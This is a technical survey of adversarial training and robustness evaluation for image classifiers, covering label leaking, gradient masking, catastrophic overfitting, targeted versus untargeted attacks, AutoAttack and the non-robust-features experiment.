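Adversarial training mixes altered pictures, with their correct labels, into a network's training data. Before 2016, researchers had done this only with small datasets. Kurakin and colleagues extended it to ImageNet and made the altered pictures with the one-step least-likely-class attack (step l.l.). The attack takes little compute, which mattered because their training run needed more than 100 million altered pictures.

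### The training loop

Kurakin and colleagues used 50 machines in parallel, and each machine repeated these steps:

1. Read 32 pictures from the training set.
2. For 16 of them, draw a budget ε between 0 and 16 and make a step l.l. picture using the network's current weights.
3. Replace the 16 originals with their altered versions.
4. Compute the loss on the mixed batch, using the correct label for every picture, and adjust the weights.

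The loss gives the altered pictures less weight than the clean ones:

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k) + \lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}} J(X_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{\text{altered}} J(X_i^{adv}, y_i)\Big)$$

Here $m$ is 32, $k$ is 16 and λ is 0.3, so the adversarial images make up half the batch but only 23% of the weight in the loss.

The budget ε varies because training with a fixed value made the network robust only to that value. Each ε is the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, cut off at 16, so small budgets are more common than large ones. Mixing clean and altered pictures in each batch was also important, because the network used batch normalisation, which rescales its internal values using averages over the batch.

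The table compares the accuracy of this network with that of a normally trained one.

| Attack | Standard, ε = 4 | Adversarial training, ε = 4 | Standard, ε = 16 | Adversarial training, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step l.l. | 27.2% | 74.0% | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative least-likely | 5.5% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.1% | 25.2% | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The adversarially trained network classified step l.l. examples almost as accurately as clean pictures, and its clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. The training gave almost no protection against iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this gave no robustness and lowered clean accuracy. They suspected that much larger networks might be needed.

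The step l.l. figures are suspicious even on their own. Raising the budget from 4 to 16 should make an attack more harmful, but accuracy hardly changed.

### Label leaking

The obvious choice for one-step adversarial training is the fast gradient sign method, which uses the true label. But when Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with this method and tested it against the same attack, the attack raised its accuracy from 76.6% on clean pictures to 87.0% at ε = 16.

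This effect is called label leaking. The attack follows the gradient for the true label, so the pattern it adds depends on that label. During training, the network receives many such patterns with the correct labels and learns to recognise them. At test time, the attack uses the true label again, so the network can identify the label from the pattern, even for pictures it would otherwise get wrong.

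"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" defines a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies a picture perturbed using the true label but misclassifies the same picture perturbed without it. The paper also reexamines an older network for handwritten digits and finds at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test pictures. The attack caused far more errors than that, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaking.

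Adversarial training can avoid using the true label by targeting the least-likely class or a random one. After 90,000 training steps, networks trained this way scored 72.2% and 72.5%, respectively, on fast-gradient pictures at ε = 16, compared with 36.7% without adversarial training. The least-likely class had no advantage over a random target. Networks trained with their own predicted label in place of the true one scored only 40.0%. It isn't obvious why, since the two labels are usually the same.

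A perturbation toward the least likely class can still depend on the true class. When the network is confident and correct, the gradient formula given earlier reduces to roughly $\nabla z_{LL} - \nabla z_{true}$. When the network is wrong, the predicted class replaces the true one in the formula, so a step l.l. test can't directly reveal a true label the network has missed, but a fast-gradient test can. This may be why the network trained on step l.l. scored higher on fast-gradient images at ε = 8 (76.2%) than at ε = 2 (72.9%).

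*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports a much stronger effect on CIFAR-10. A network trained on one-step least-likely examples had an accuracy of 92.6% on clean images, 97.9% on fast-gradient images and 0% under a seven-step attack. Avoiding the true label when generating the training examples did not prevent label leaking in this experiment.

### Gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues explained why robustness to one-step attacks failed to carry over to iterative ones. The network being trained also supplies the gradients for the attack, so training can reduce the loss in two ways. It can make the network robust throughout the budget, or it can bend the loss around each picture so that a single gradient step no longer finds the harmful perturbations:

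$$J(X^{step}, y_{true}) \ll \max_{\|X' - X\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(X', y_{true})$$

The second outcome is gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues found several signs of it in the network from 2016. The loss after a step l.l. attack was 7% of what an iterative attack reached, compared with 19% on a standard Inception v3. The similarity between one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. However, the network's gradients were larger on average than the standard network's.

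At a budget of about 16, step l.l. caused errors on 26.6% of pictures when the attacker used the defended network's own gradients, but on 35% to 36% when the perturbations came from other networks. An attacker with full access to the defended network should do at least as well as one without that access. Perturbations made on the defended network also fooled Inception v4 less often, on 31.1% of pictures, compared with 39.2% for those made on a standard Inception v3.

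If the loss is distorted mainly close to the picture, an attacker can get around the problem by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues spent half the budget on a random step and the rest on a step l.l. attack:

$$X' = X + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\operatorname{sign}(\mathcal{N}), \qquad X^{adv} = X' - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{X'} J(X', y_{LL})\big)$$

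Here $\mathcal{N}$ is random noise. The attack still needs one gradient, but it raised the defended network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random direction was more effective than the gradient for the first step. On the standard network, the two-step attack was stronger, as expected.

### Training on other networks' examples

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues generated some of the adversarial training examples using fixed, already trained networks, so that the network in training couldn't weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients. Their method, called ensemble adversarial training, alternates between the network itself and the fixed networks as the source of the examples. Half of each batch still consists of step l.l. images.

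The table shows error rates at a budget of about 16. The last column gives the highest error rate among 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

| Network | Training | Clean | Own step l.l. | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| | Step l.l. | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
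| | Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| | Step l.l. | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training improved resistance to transferred attacks but slightly reduced clean accuracy. Adding a third fixed network gave almost no further benefit, which supports Tramèr and colleagues' view that the benefit comes more from separating the attack from the network during training than from variety. Iterative attacks with full access to these networks still defeated them about as easily as they defeated the 2016 network.

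The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 ranked first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences, with 95.3% accuracy on the attacked pictures. But stronger transfer attacks soon followed. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes an untargeted attack that fooled the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks on 63% and 58% of pictures, though neither network was used to generate them. The same team's targeted attack transferred poorly.

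*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports that defended networks rely on different parts of a picture than standard networks do, so a perturbation fitted closely to a standard network tends to fail against a defended one. Its attack combines gradient smoothing with momentum and random resizing. With four standard networks as sources and ε = 16, this attack fooled the three ensemble-trained networks on 78% to 85% of pictures, compared with 13% to 28% for the fast gradient sign method.

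Tramèr and colleagues proved that robustness to the training attacks would extend to a future attack only if that attack was not much stronger on average. The later attacks were much stronger, so the guarantee did not apply to them.

### More steps, or a better single step

Multi-step training deals with masking more directly. Mądry and colleagues treated training as a contest in which the attack looks for the worst perturbation within the budget and the training program then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the resulting loss:

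$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(X_i + \delta, y_i)$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum using the true label, but Kurakin and colleagues had already found that label leaking disappears with iterative attacks, presumably because the perturbations are harder to predict. Multi-step training therefore does not require a least-likely target. However, an attack with $N$ steps makes training roughly $N$ times slower.

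In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to single-step training with the true label, but started each step from a random point within the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, accuracy under a 50-step attack was 0% without the random start and 46% with the random start and a slightly longer step. Seven-step training reached 51% but took more than five times as long.

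Training on ImageNet with Wong and colleagues' method took 12 hours on four graphics cards. Under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, accuracy was 43.4% at ε = 2 and 30.2% at ε = 4. Kurakin and colleagues reported 74.0% at ε = 4, but their network's accuracy fell to 7.5% under the iterative least-likely attack. Real robustness also came with a much larger loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Wong and colleagues' networks classified only 60.9% of these correctly at ε = 2 and 55.5% at ε = 4.

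### The sudden collapse of one-step training

Wong and colleagues also named a failure, "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network trained with one-step attacks gains some robustness at first, then loses all of it within a single pass through the training data. They suspected that this failure had spoiled earlier attempts.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a collapse on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under the fast gradient sign method rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same time, the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point fell from 0.95 to 0.05. As in the network from 2016, a single gradient was no longer useful for estimating the loss around the image.

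Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised the gradient similarity from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a comparable cause in deep networks.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also argued that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over short distances. Shortening the ordinary step from 8 to 7, with no randomness, gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for the random start. Wong and colleagues had thought the random start helped by exposing the network to perturbations throughout the permitted range. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with PGD but moved every pixel change to the edge of the budget, and it was just as robust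 as with ordinary PGD.

Even with the random start, training collapsed on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented this with GradAlign, an extra loss term that penalises differences between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. It made training about three times slower. On ImageNet, they saw no collapse at ε = 2 or 4, even without GradAlign. At ε = 6, training collapsed early with a random start but not without one, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 pattern. They did not repeat the ImageNet runs.

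Other one-step attacks can cause the same failure. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports it in training with a one-step version of DeepFool. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several later fixes, including better starting points and larger perturbations without clipping, but describes the cause as still poorly explained.

### Whether the least-likely target still has a use

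*Bilateral Adversarial Training* compared three choices of label for one-step training on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under a seven-step untargeted attack with ε = 8.

| Label used to make the training examples | No random start in training | Random start in training |
|---|---|---|
| True label | 0% | 48.0% |
| Least-likely class | 0% | 36.0% |
| Runner-up class | 40.3% | 48.4% |

The least-likely class was the worst choice once training included a random start, probably because a single step towards such an unlikely class is too weak an attack. The network trained with the true label and a random start kept 75.5% accuracy under a one-step least-likely attack, but only about 55% under a one-step attack that used the true label or the runner-up class. These results are from CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so the ranking may differ on ImageNet.

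Wong and colleagues' ImageNet recipe uses the true label, and Tian and colleagues adopted the recipe for their ImageNet network in 2021. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (Hou, Han and Li, 2023) describes untargeted attacks as widely used in both adversarial training and testing. Least-likely targets have no clear role in these methods. They helped avoid label leaking in one-step training, but random starts or additional steps now prevent it with stronger examples.

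### Giving similar classes more weight

Hou and colleagues took the opposite approach to least-likely training and concentrated on the classes a network confuses most easily. Since untargeted attacks tend towards similar classes, they reasoned, a defence should work hardest on separating those. Their loss uses the angle $\theta_j$ between a picture's features and the template for class $j$:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{g_y s\cos\theta_y}}{e^{g_y s\cos\theta_y} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{g_j s\cos\theta_j}}, \qquad g_y = 1 - \cos\theta_y + \beta, \quad g_j = \cos\theta_j + \beta$$

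The constant $s$ sets the size of the logits, and β keeps the weights from reaching zero. With β = 0.2, a wrong class whose template has a cosine of 0.6 with the picture gets a weight of 0.8, while one with a cosine of 0.1 gets 0.3. For a picture of a dog, "cat" would therefore usually get a larger weight than "truck". The weights change during training as the network's representation of the picture changes. A second term penalises differences between the class probabilities for the original and altered pictures, especially for classes that were probable for the original.

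The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. TRADES penalises changes in the network's output under attack, and MART gives more weight to misclassified pictures.

| Training method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 84.4% | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| TRADES | 82.1% | 51.8% | 47.3% |
| MART | 83.1% | 54.9% | 47.9% |
| Hou and colleagues | 84.1% | 58.3% | 48.1% |

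Hou and colleagues' method beats TRADES by 6.5 points under PGD but by only 0.8 points under AutoAttack, a difference that may be within the error of the comparison. In the same table, Mądry and colleagues' method scores higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, which is odd because AutoAttack is the stronger attack. On a larger network, Hou and colleagues' method beat TRADES by 1.5 points under AutoAttack, with the TRADES figure taken from another paper.

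The scale of the logits may explain part of the gap between the two tests. Hou and colleagues fix the lengths of the features and templates, which keeps the logits small. Tian and colleagues tested a different defence that also normalises features and templates, and found that multiplying its logits by 50 before computing the attack's loss cut accuracy under PGD from 60.7% to 50.4%. Ordinary PGD had overstated that network's robustness, and it could also overstate the robustness of Hou and colleagues' defence.

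The reweighting contributed only a small part of the gain under PGD. Hou and colleagues' network scored 54.6% with neither the class weights nor the new penalty, 56.1% with the weights alone, 58.7% with the penalty alone, and 59.6% with both.

Changing the weights can also move robustness from one class to another. Tian and colleagues lowered the weight on robustness only for dogs in TRADES training. Accuracy under attack rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats but fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs. Hou and colleagues tested their method only on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, so it is unclear how it would work on ImageNet, which has far more classes that are similar to each other.

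## Testing defences with random targets

The main figures reported for two well-known ImageNet defences of 2018, adversarial logit pairing and feature denoising, came from targeted attacks, mostly with random targets. The figure for adversarial logit pairing collapsed when other researchers ran a similar attack for longer. Feature denoising held up against random targets, but under an untargeted attack the network misclassified more than nine in ten pictures.

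### Why a random target is the easier test for a defence

Within a given budget, an attacker can push a picture into some wrong classes but not into others. Let $R(X)$ be the set of wrong classes within reach of picture $X$. A perfect untargeted attack succeeds whenever this set contains anything at all. A perfect random-target attack succeeds only if the draw happens to fall in the set. If 3 of the 999 wrong classes are within reach, a random target succeeds 0.3% of the time and the untargeted attack always does. Over $N$ pictures, the two success rates are related by

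$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{|R(X_i)|}{999} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\,|R(X_i)| \ge 1\,\big]$$

with random targets on the left and untargeted attacks on the right. Ideal robust accuracy against random targets can therefore never be lower than against untargeted attacks.

Real attacks can break this rule because they don't find every adversarial example within the allowed perturbation, as happened with the weak untargeted attack in the 2016 experiments by Kurakin and colleagues.

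In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) ran both kinds of attack on the same networks at ε = 4, using 1,000 pictures. They counted a random-target attack as successful only if the network gave the picture the chosen label. Their training method penalises a network when its loss departs from a straight line near a training picture.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Success rate, random targets |
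|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| Local linearity | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |

A success rate of 0.5% means that the attack could reach about five of the 999 wrong classes for an average picture. Untargeted attacks lower each network's accuracy by 25 to 31 points, although the last column alone makes all three look almost invulnerable. That column also shows little difference between the defences, with a spread of one picture in 1,000, even though the third network is more than seven points better than the others against untargeted attacks.

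### The case for random targets

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used random targets for all their ImageNet attacks because an untargeted attack may only change the label from German shepherd to Doberman, which may not mean much. Hitting a chosen target is also strictly harder, so success is better evidence of an attack's strength. But they added that for a defence, the harder task is to withstand untargeted attacks.

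Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, cited the first half of this advice as their reason for training and testing only with targeted attacks. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, replied that the advice was about evaluating attacks, not about showing that a defence is secure. Their reply carries some weight because Athalye co-wrote both it and the original advice. It is also logically correct, because targeted attacks are harder to achieve than untargeted ones, so a defence that stops them may still fail against untargeted attacks.

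Random targets are an imperfect way to exclude trivial errors. Some random targets for a husky are other dogs, and if the score is accuracy, a picture that misses its target and is classified as a similar breed still counts as an error. Random targets also exclude serious errors. If an attack can reach exactly one remote class, a random target will be that class about once in a thousand tries. The superclass attacks of Kumano and colleagues work better because they ignore swaps between related classes but accept any class outside the group.

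### Four defences and their later tests

The table compares the original claims for four ImageNet defences with later results. In every later test, the attacker had full access to the network and knew how the defence worked.

| Defence | Original test | Claimed accuracy | Later test | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | Normalised L2 change of 0.01 | Over 60% | Random targets, 100 to 10,000 steps | 0% |
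| Random resizing | Attack on a few fixed resizing patterns | 32.8% | Random targets, ε = 8, 100 to 10,000 steps | 0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | Random and least-likely targets, ε = 16, at most 10 steps | 27.9% | Random targets, ε = 16, up to 1,000 steps | 0.6% |
| Feature denoising | Random targets, ε = 16, 2,000 steps | 42.6% | Untargeted, ε = 16 | 7.5% |

The first two results come from a study by Athalye and colleagues of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine relied on some form of gradient masking.

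The first defence alters each picture before the network sees it, for instance by compressing it or rebuilding it from patches of clean pictures. Some of these operations have no useful gradient, so Athalye and colleagues ran the real operation when computing the network's answer but treated it as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. The second defence resizes the picture at random and pads it with zeros. Averaging the gradient over random samples of the resizing and padding patterns was enough to defeat it, though its designers had thought it computationally impossible to attack all the possible patterns. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

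Both attacks reached the random target on every picture. The budget for the second defence was 8, but the size of the change in the first case is uncertain. The paper's text gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05 on the 0–1 scale, or about 13 units per pixel value, while its summary table gives 0.005, or about one unit.

Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so these results show that the defences fail against untargeted attacks too. A failed attack on a random target is much less informative.

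### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing adds a term to the loss used in adversarial training. For each training picture $X_i$ and its altered version $X_i^{adv}$, the term penalises the distance between the two sets of logits, written $z(\cdot)$:

$$J_{\text{total}} = J + \lambda \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\| z(X_i) - z(X_i^{adv}) \big\|^2$$

Here $J$ is the usual loss on a batch of $m$ pictures and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training only teaches the network to give both versions of a picture the same label. Kannan and colleagues hoped that the penalty would also teach it that the two versions are nearly the same.

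They trained an Inception v3 network and attacked it in eight ways, four with random targets and four with the least-likely class. Its lowest accuracy across the eight attacks was 27.9%. A network trained with their own version of PGD training, without the extra term, scored 3.9%, and the network Kurakin and colleagues trained in 2016 scored 1.5%. The least-likely targets can't have made this a severe test, since those classes are usually among the hardest to reach.

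Engstrom and colleagues raised the number of steps in the attack code that came with the defence from 20 to 100, and this alone lowered accuracy significantly. With their own PGD attack and up to 1,000 steps, they reached the random target for 98.6% of the pictures. On average, the attack could therefore move a picture into at least 985 of the 999 wrong classes. An untargeted attack left 0.1% of the answers correct, compared with 0.6% under random targets, so the choice of target had not made the defence look strong. Plots of the loss around individual pictures showed a bumpier surface than on an ordinary network, so the attack needed more steps but still succeeded.

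The two results come from different models. The designers acknowledged the new result but said that the figures in their paper came from models they had not released. The 27.9% is also for Inception v3, whereas Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network. The designers' paper reported 30.2% for a ResNet-101. The new attack shows that the released network had almost no robustness. It doesn't strictly show the same for the unreleased ones, although a test of at most 10 steps gives little reason to trust them.

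### Feature denoising

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) observed that a small perturbation of the pixels becomes strong noise in a network's internal features. They added blocks to a ResNet-152 that replace each feature with a weighted average of the features across the whole picture. They then trained the network entirely on adversarial pictures, made with 30 steps of PGD towards random targets at ε = 16.

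The test of the denoising network avoided the previous defence's mistake. It used random targets on all 50,000 validation pictures and kept increasing the number of attack steps. Accuracy was 55.7% after 10 steps, 45.5% after 100 and 42.6% after 2,000, with little change between 1,000 and 2,000. The same network without the denoising blocks scored 39.2% after 2,000 steps. On unaltered pictures, the denoising network scored 65.3%.

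Qin and colleagues attacked the published networks at the same budget. Their untargeted attack, which counts any wrong label as a success, left an accuracy of 7.5% with denoising and 6.3% without. Their random-target attack succeeded on 38% and 40% of the pictures, respectively. The 38% is consistent with the original claim, because up to 62% of the pictures could still keep the right label. The original figure was sound for random targets, but it was more than five times the accuracy left by the untargeted attack.

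The advantage of the denoising blocks shrank as well, from 3.4 points under random targets to 1.2 points, or 12 pictures out of 1,000. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, applied a stronger untargeted attack to both networks and found them equally robust. They stressed that this need not conflict with the original comparison. Denoising may well reduce the number of classes an attack can reach from a given picture without reducing it to zero, which would make attacks with random targets succeed less often.

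It may also be unreasonable to expect any network to withstand attacks with a budget of 16. Qin and colleagues thought so, because people can see changes of that size in their pictures. Later ImageNet tests mostly use a budget of 4.

### Many targets in place of one

The stronger method, which Gowal and colleagues call MultiTargeted, is an untargeted attack made of targeted ones:

1. Choose a wrong class $t$.
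2. Start from a random point within the budget and run PGD to raise $z_t - z_y$, the target's logit minus the true class's.
3. If the network gives any wrong label along the way, whether $t$ or another, count the picture as fooled.
4. Otherwise return to step 1 with the next class.

Each run of this test resembles a random-target test, but the picture counts as robust only if the attack fails for every target. The attack therefore gets many attempts instead of one.

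It is less obvious why the method should beat an attack that raises the margin loss, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, since a positive margin is exactly what an untargeted attacker wants. The trouble is that the margin loss follows whichever rival is ahead at the moment. Suppose that an attacker can change a picture of a husky in one direction only, by an amount δ between −1 and 1, and that two rivals compare with the husky as follows:

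$$z_{\text{malamute}} - z_{\text{husky}} = -1 + 0.8\,\delta, \qquad z_{\text{wolf}} - z_{\text{husky}} = -1 - 1.2\,\delta$$

The malamute can never win, because it is 0.2 behind even at δ = 1. The wolf wins by 0.2 at δ = −1. From a positive starting δ, the malamute is the closer rival, so the margin loss drives δ up to 1 and the attack fails. The attack succeeds only from a negative start, which a random draw gives half the time, so two random starts have a 75% chance of success. An attack that targets "wolf" moves δ towards −1 from any starting point, so targeting each rival once always works.

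Gowal and colleagues repeated a test of this kind on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When a successful perturbation existed, PGD with two random starts found one 96.2% of the time. The rate was 100% when perturbations could reach both wrong classes, but 92.4% when they could reach only one. Ordinary untargeted attacks are therefore most likely to overstate robustness on good classifiers, where perturbations can reach few wrong classes.

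They also proved that the method finds the best perturbation if the logits are linear everywhere within the budget and the attacker makes one run for each wrong class. The difference between two logits is then linear too, so a search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the best one. The proof requires the set of allowed perturbations to be convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The usual limit on each pixel value meets this condition.

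Adversarially trained networks tend to be close to linear near the training images, which is why MultiTargeted works well on them. In tests by Qin and colleagues, one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 55.3% under an ordinary untargeted attack and 49.8% when the attack tried all nine wrong classes. The advantage disappears on less linear networks. With equal computation, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits was 88.2% under ordinary PGD and 88.4% under MultiTargeted, because the loss had many false peaks and extra random starts helped more than extra targets.

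### Why the highest-ranked classes come first

Trying all 999 targets on ImageNet is rarely practical. Qin and colleagues left it out because it could take several days even on 50 graphics cards. Gowal and colleagues therefore let the tester try only the wrong classes with the highest logits. These classes start with the smallest logit gaps from the correct class and are usually the nearest. On all three ImageNet networks they tested, targeting only the top two classes beat ordinary PGD with the same amount of computing.

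Choosing target classes at random would waste most of the effort. If an attack can push a picture into only three classes, a random sample of 100 classes, such as Carlini and Wagner used, misses all three about 73% of the time. The ranking isn't perfect either, but Melamed and colleagues' improved ranking hardly changed robust accuracy.

A tester can save more time by trying the target classes in ranked order and stopping at the first success, as *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) proposes. If the attack succeeds with the runner-up class, that picture needs only one run. The tester goes through the full list only for pictures on which the attack keeps failing.

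Choosing the best target may matter less than sticking to a reasonable one. *Opportunistic Target Selection* studied black-box attacks that start untargeted and then commit to the leading class. These attacks closed nearly the whole gap between an untargeted attack and one given the best target in advance, even though they often committed to a class other than the best one. One of the attacks typically committed after about a dozen steps.

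### AutoAttack

By early 2019, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, could write that other researchers quickly showed most papers on new defences to be wrong. Part of the problem was that every team chose its own attack and settings. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove that choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- an untargeted version of PGD with cross-entropy loss;
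- a targeted version of PGD, run once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary, aimed at the same nine classes;
- Square Attack, which changes the picture at random, keeps what helps and uses no gradients.

Both versions of PGD adjust their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget and halve them when progress stalls, returning each time to the best point so far. The targeted version maximises

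$$L = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest logit, $z_{\pi_3}$ the third highest and $z_{\pi_4}$ the fourth. The numerator is the gap that the attacker has to close. The denominator cancels the scale of the logits, so a network can't weaken the attack by making them all larger. With logits of 5 for "husky", 4 for "malamute", 2 for "wolf" and −3 for "airliner", the loss for the target "malamute" is −1/5.5, or −0.18. Multiplying every logit by ten gives −10/55, the same number.

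A picture counts as robust only if none of the four attacks fools the network on it. Athalye and colleagues had recommended counting this way, using the best attack for each picture instead of the best attack on average. Two attacks that each fool a network on half the pictures may together fool it on many more.

Croce and Hein compared a targeted version of PGD with an untargeted one that used a similar loss. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version gave the lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases, once by more than 12 points. On an ImageNet network at ε = 4, accuracy was 32.0% under the untargeted attack and 27.7% under the targeted one. The comparison slightly favours the targeted attack, because it had nine runs per picture and the untargeted attack had five. But Gowal and colleagues found the same advantage when both attacks used equal computation, so the extra runs are unlikely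 to explain all of it.

The full set of four attacks lowered the ImageNet figure only from 27.7% to 27.6%, or one picture in 1,000. *MixedNUTS* (2024) reports that FAB and Square Attack rarely fooled its base networks on pictures where both versions of PGD had failed. FAB and Square Attack are a safeguard against unusual defences. On one CIFAR-10 network, for example, Square Attack alone cut accuracy to 20%, while the targeted PGD cut it to 32%.

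### What current benchmarks report

RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, scores networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as its standard tool, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 30 ImageNet networks in the ranking, all at ε = 4. RobustBench's main score is untargeted, since any error counts against a network. AutoAttack does use targets, but only to help find an error, and it picks the most likely wrong classes instead of random or least-likely ones.

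*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives current figures for four strong networks on 1,000 validation images at ε = 4.

| Network | No attack | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

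The best of these keeps more than twice the accuracy of the network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 with the same attack and budget. PGD alone overstates robustness by 1.6 to 4.3 points, far less than the gaps in the disputes of 2018. But with 1,000 pictures, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) uses a million pictures to address the small sample size, and introduces a loss that measures the margin between probabilities instead of logits.

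Moving to untargeted scores brought back the problem that random targets were supposed to solve. Swin-L loses 17.4 points under AutoAttack, and the score doesn't show how many of them come from swaps between similar breeds. Ozbulak and colleagues argue that evaluations should take the class hierarchy into account, and a benchmark could do so by adding a superclass attack to the untargeted test. A random-target success rate could also be useful, since it estimates how many classes an attack can reach. But at ε = 4 the rates are only 0.4% to 0.5%, so a test would need far more than 1,000 pictures to tell two defences apart.

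## Whether a perturbation carries features of its target class

When an attack makes a network classify a photograph of a husky as an airliner, the photograph still looks like a husky to a person. The perturbation may contain faint patterns that real photographs of airliners share, or it may exploit an accident in one network's weights that has nothing to do with airliners. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argued that standard attacks mostly add patterns shared with real images of the target class. To test this, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trained new networks on altered pictures that looked mislabelled to a person.

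### Features that people can't see

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, written $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

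A non-robust feature meets the first condition, because it helps with ordinary pictures, but not the second, because a small perturbation can reverse it. Standard training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. On this account, a perturbation towards "airliner" adds the airliner's non-robust features and leaves the husky's visible ones in place.

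### Training on the wrong labels

The experiment has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture and use PGD to push the picture towards it.
3. Replace the picture's label with the target.
4. Train a new network on the altered pictures and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would learn nothing from them about real pictures. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups of animals. They limited the L2 norm of each perturbation to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, either limit allows a change of about two units per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. The table gives accuracy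 on ordinary test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Targets fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

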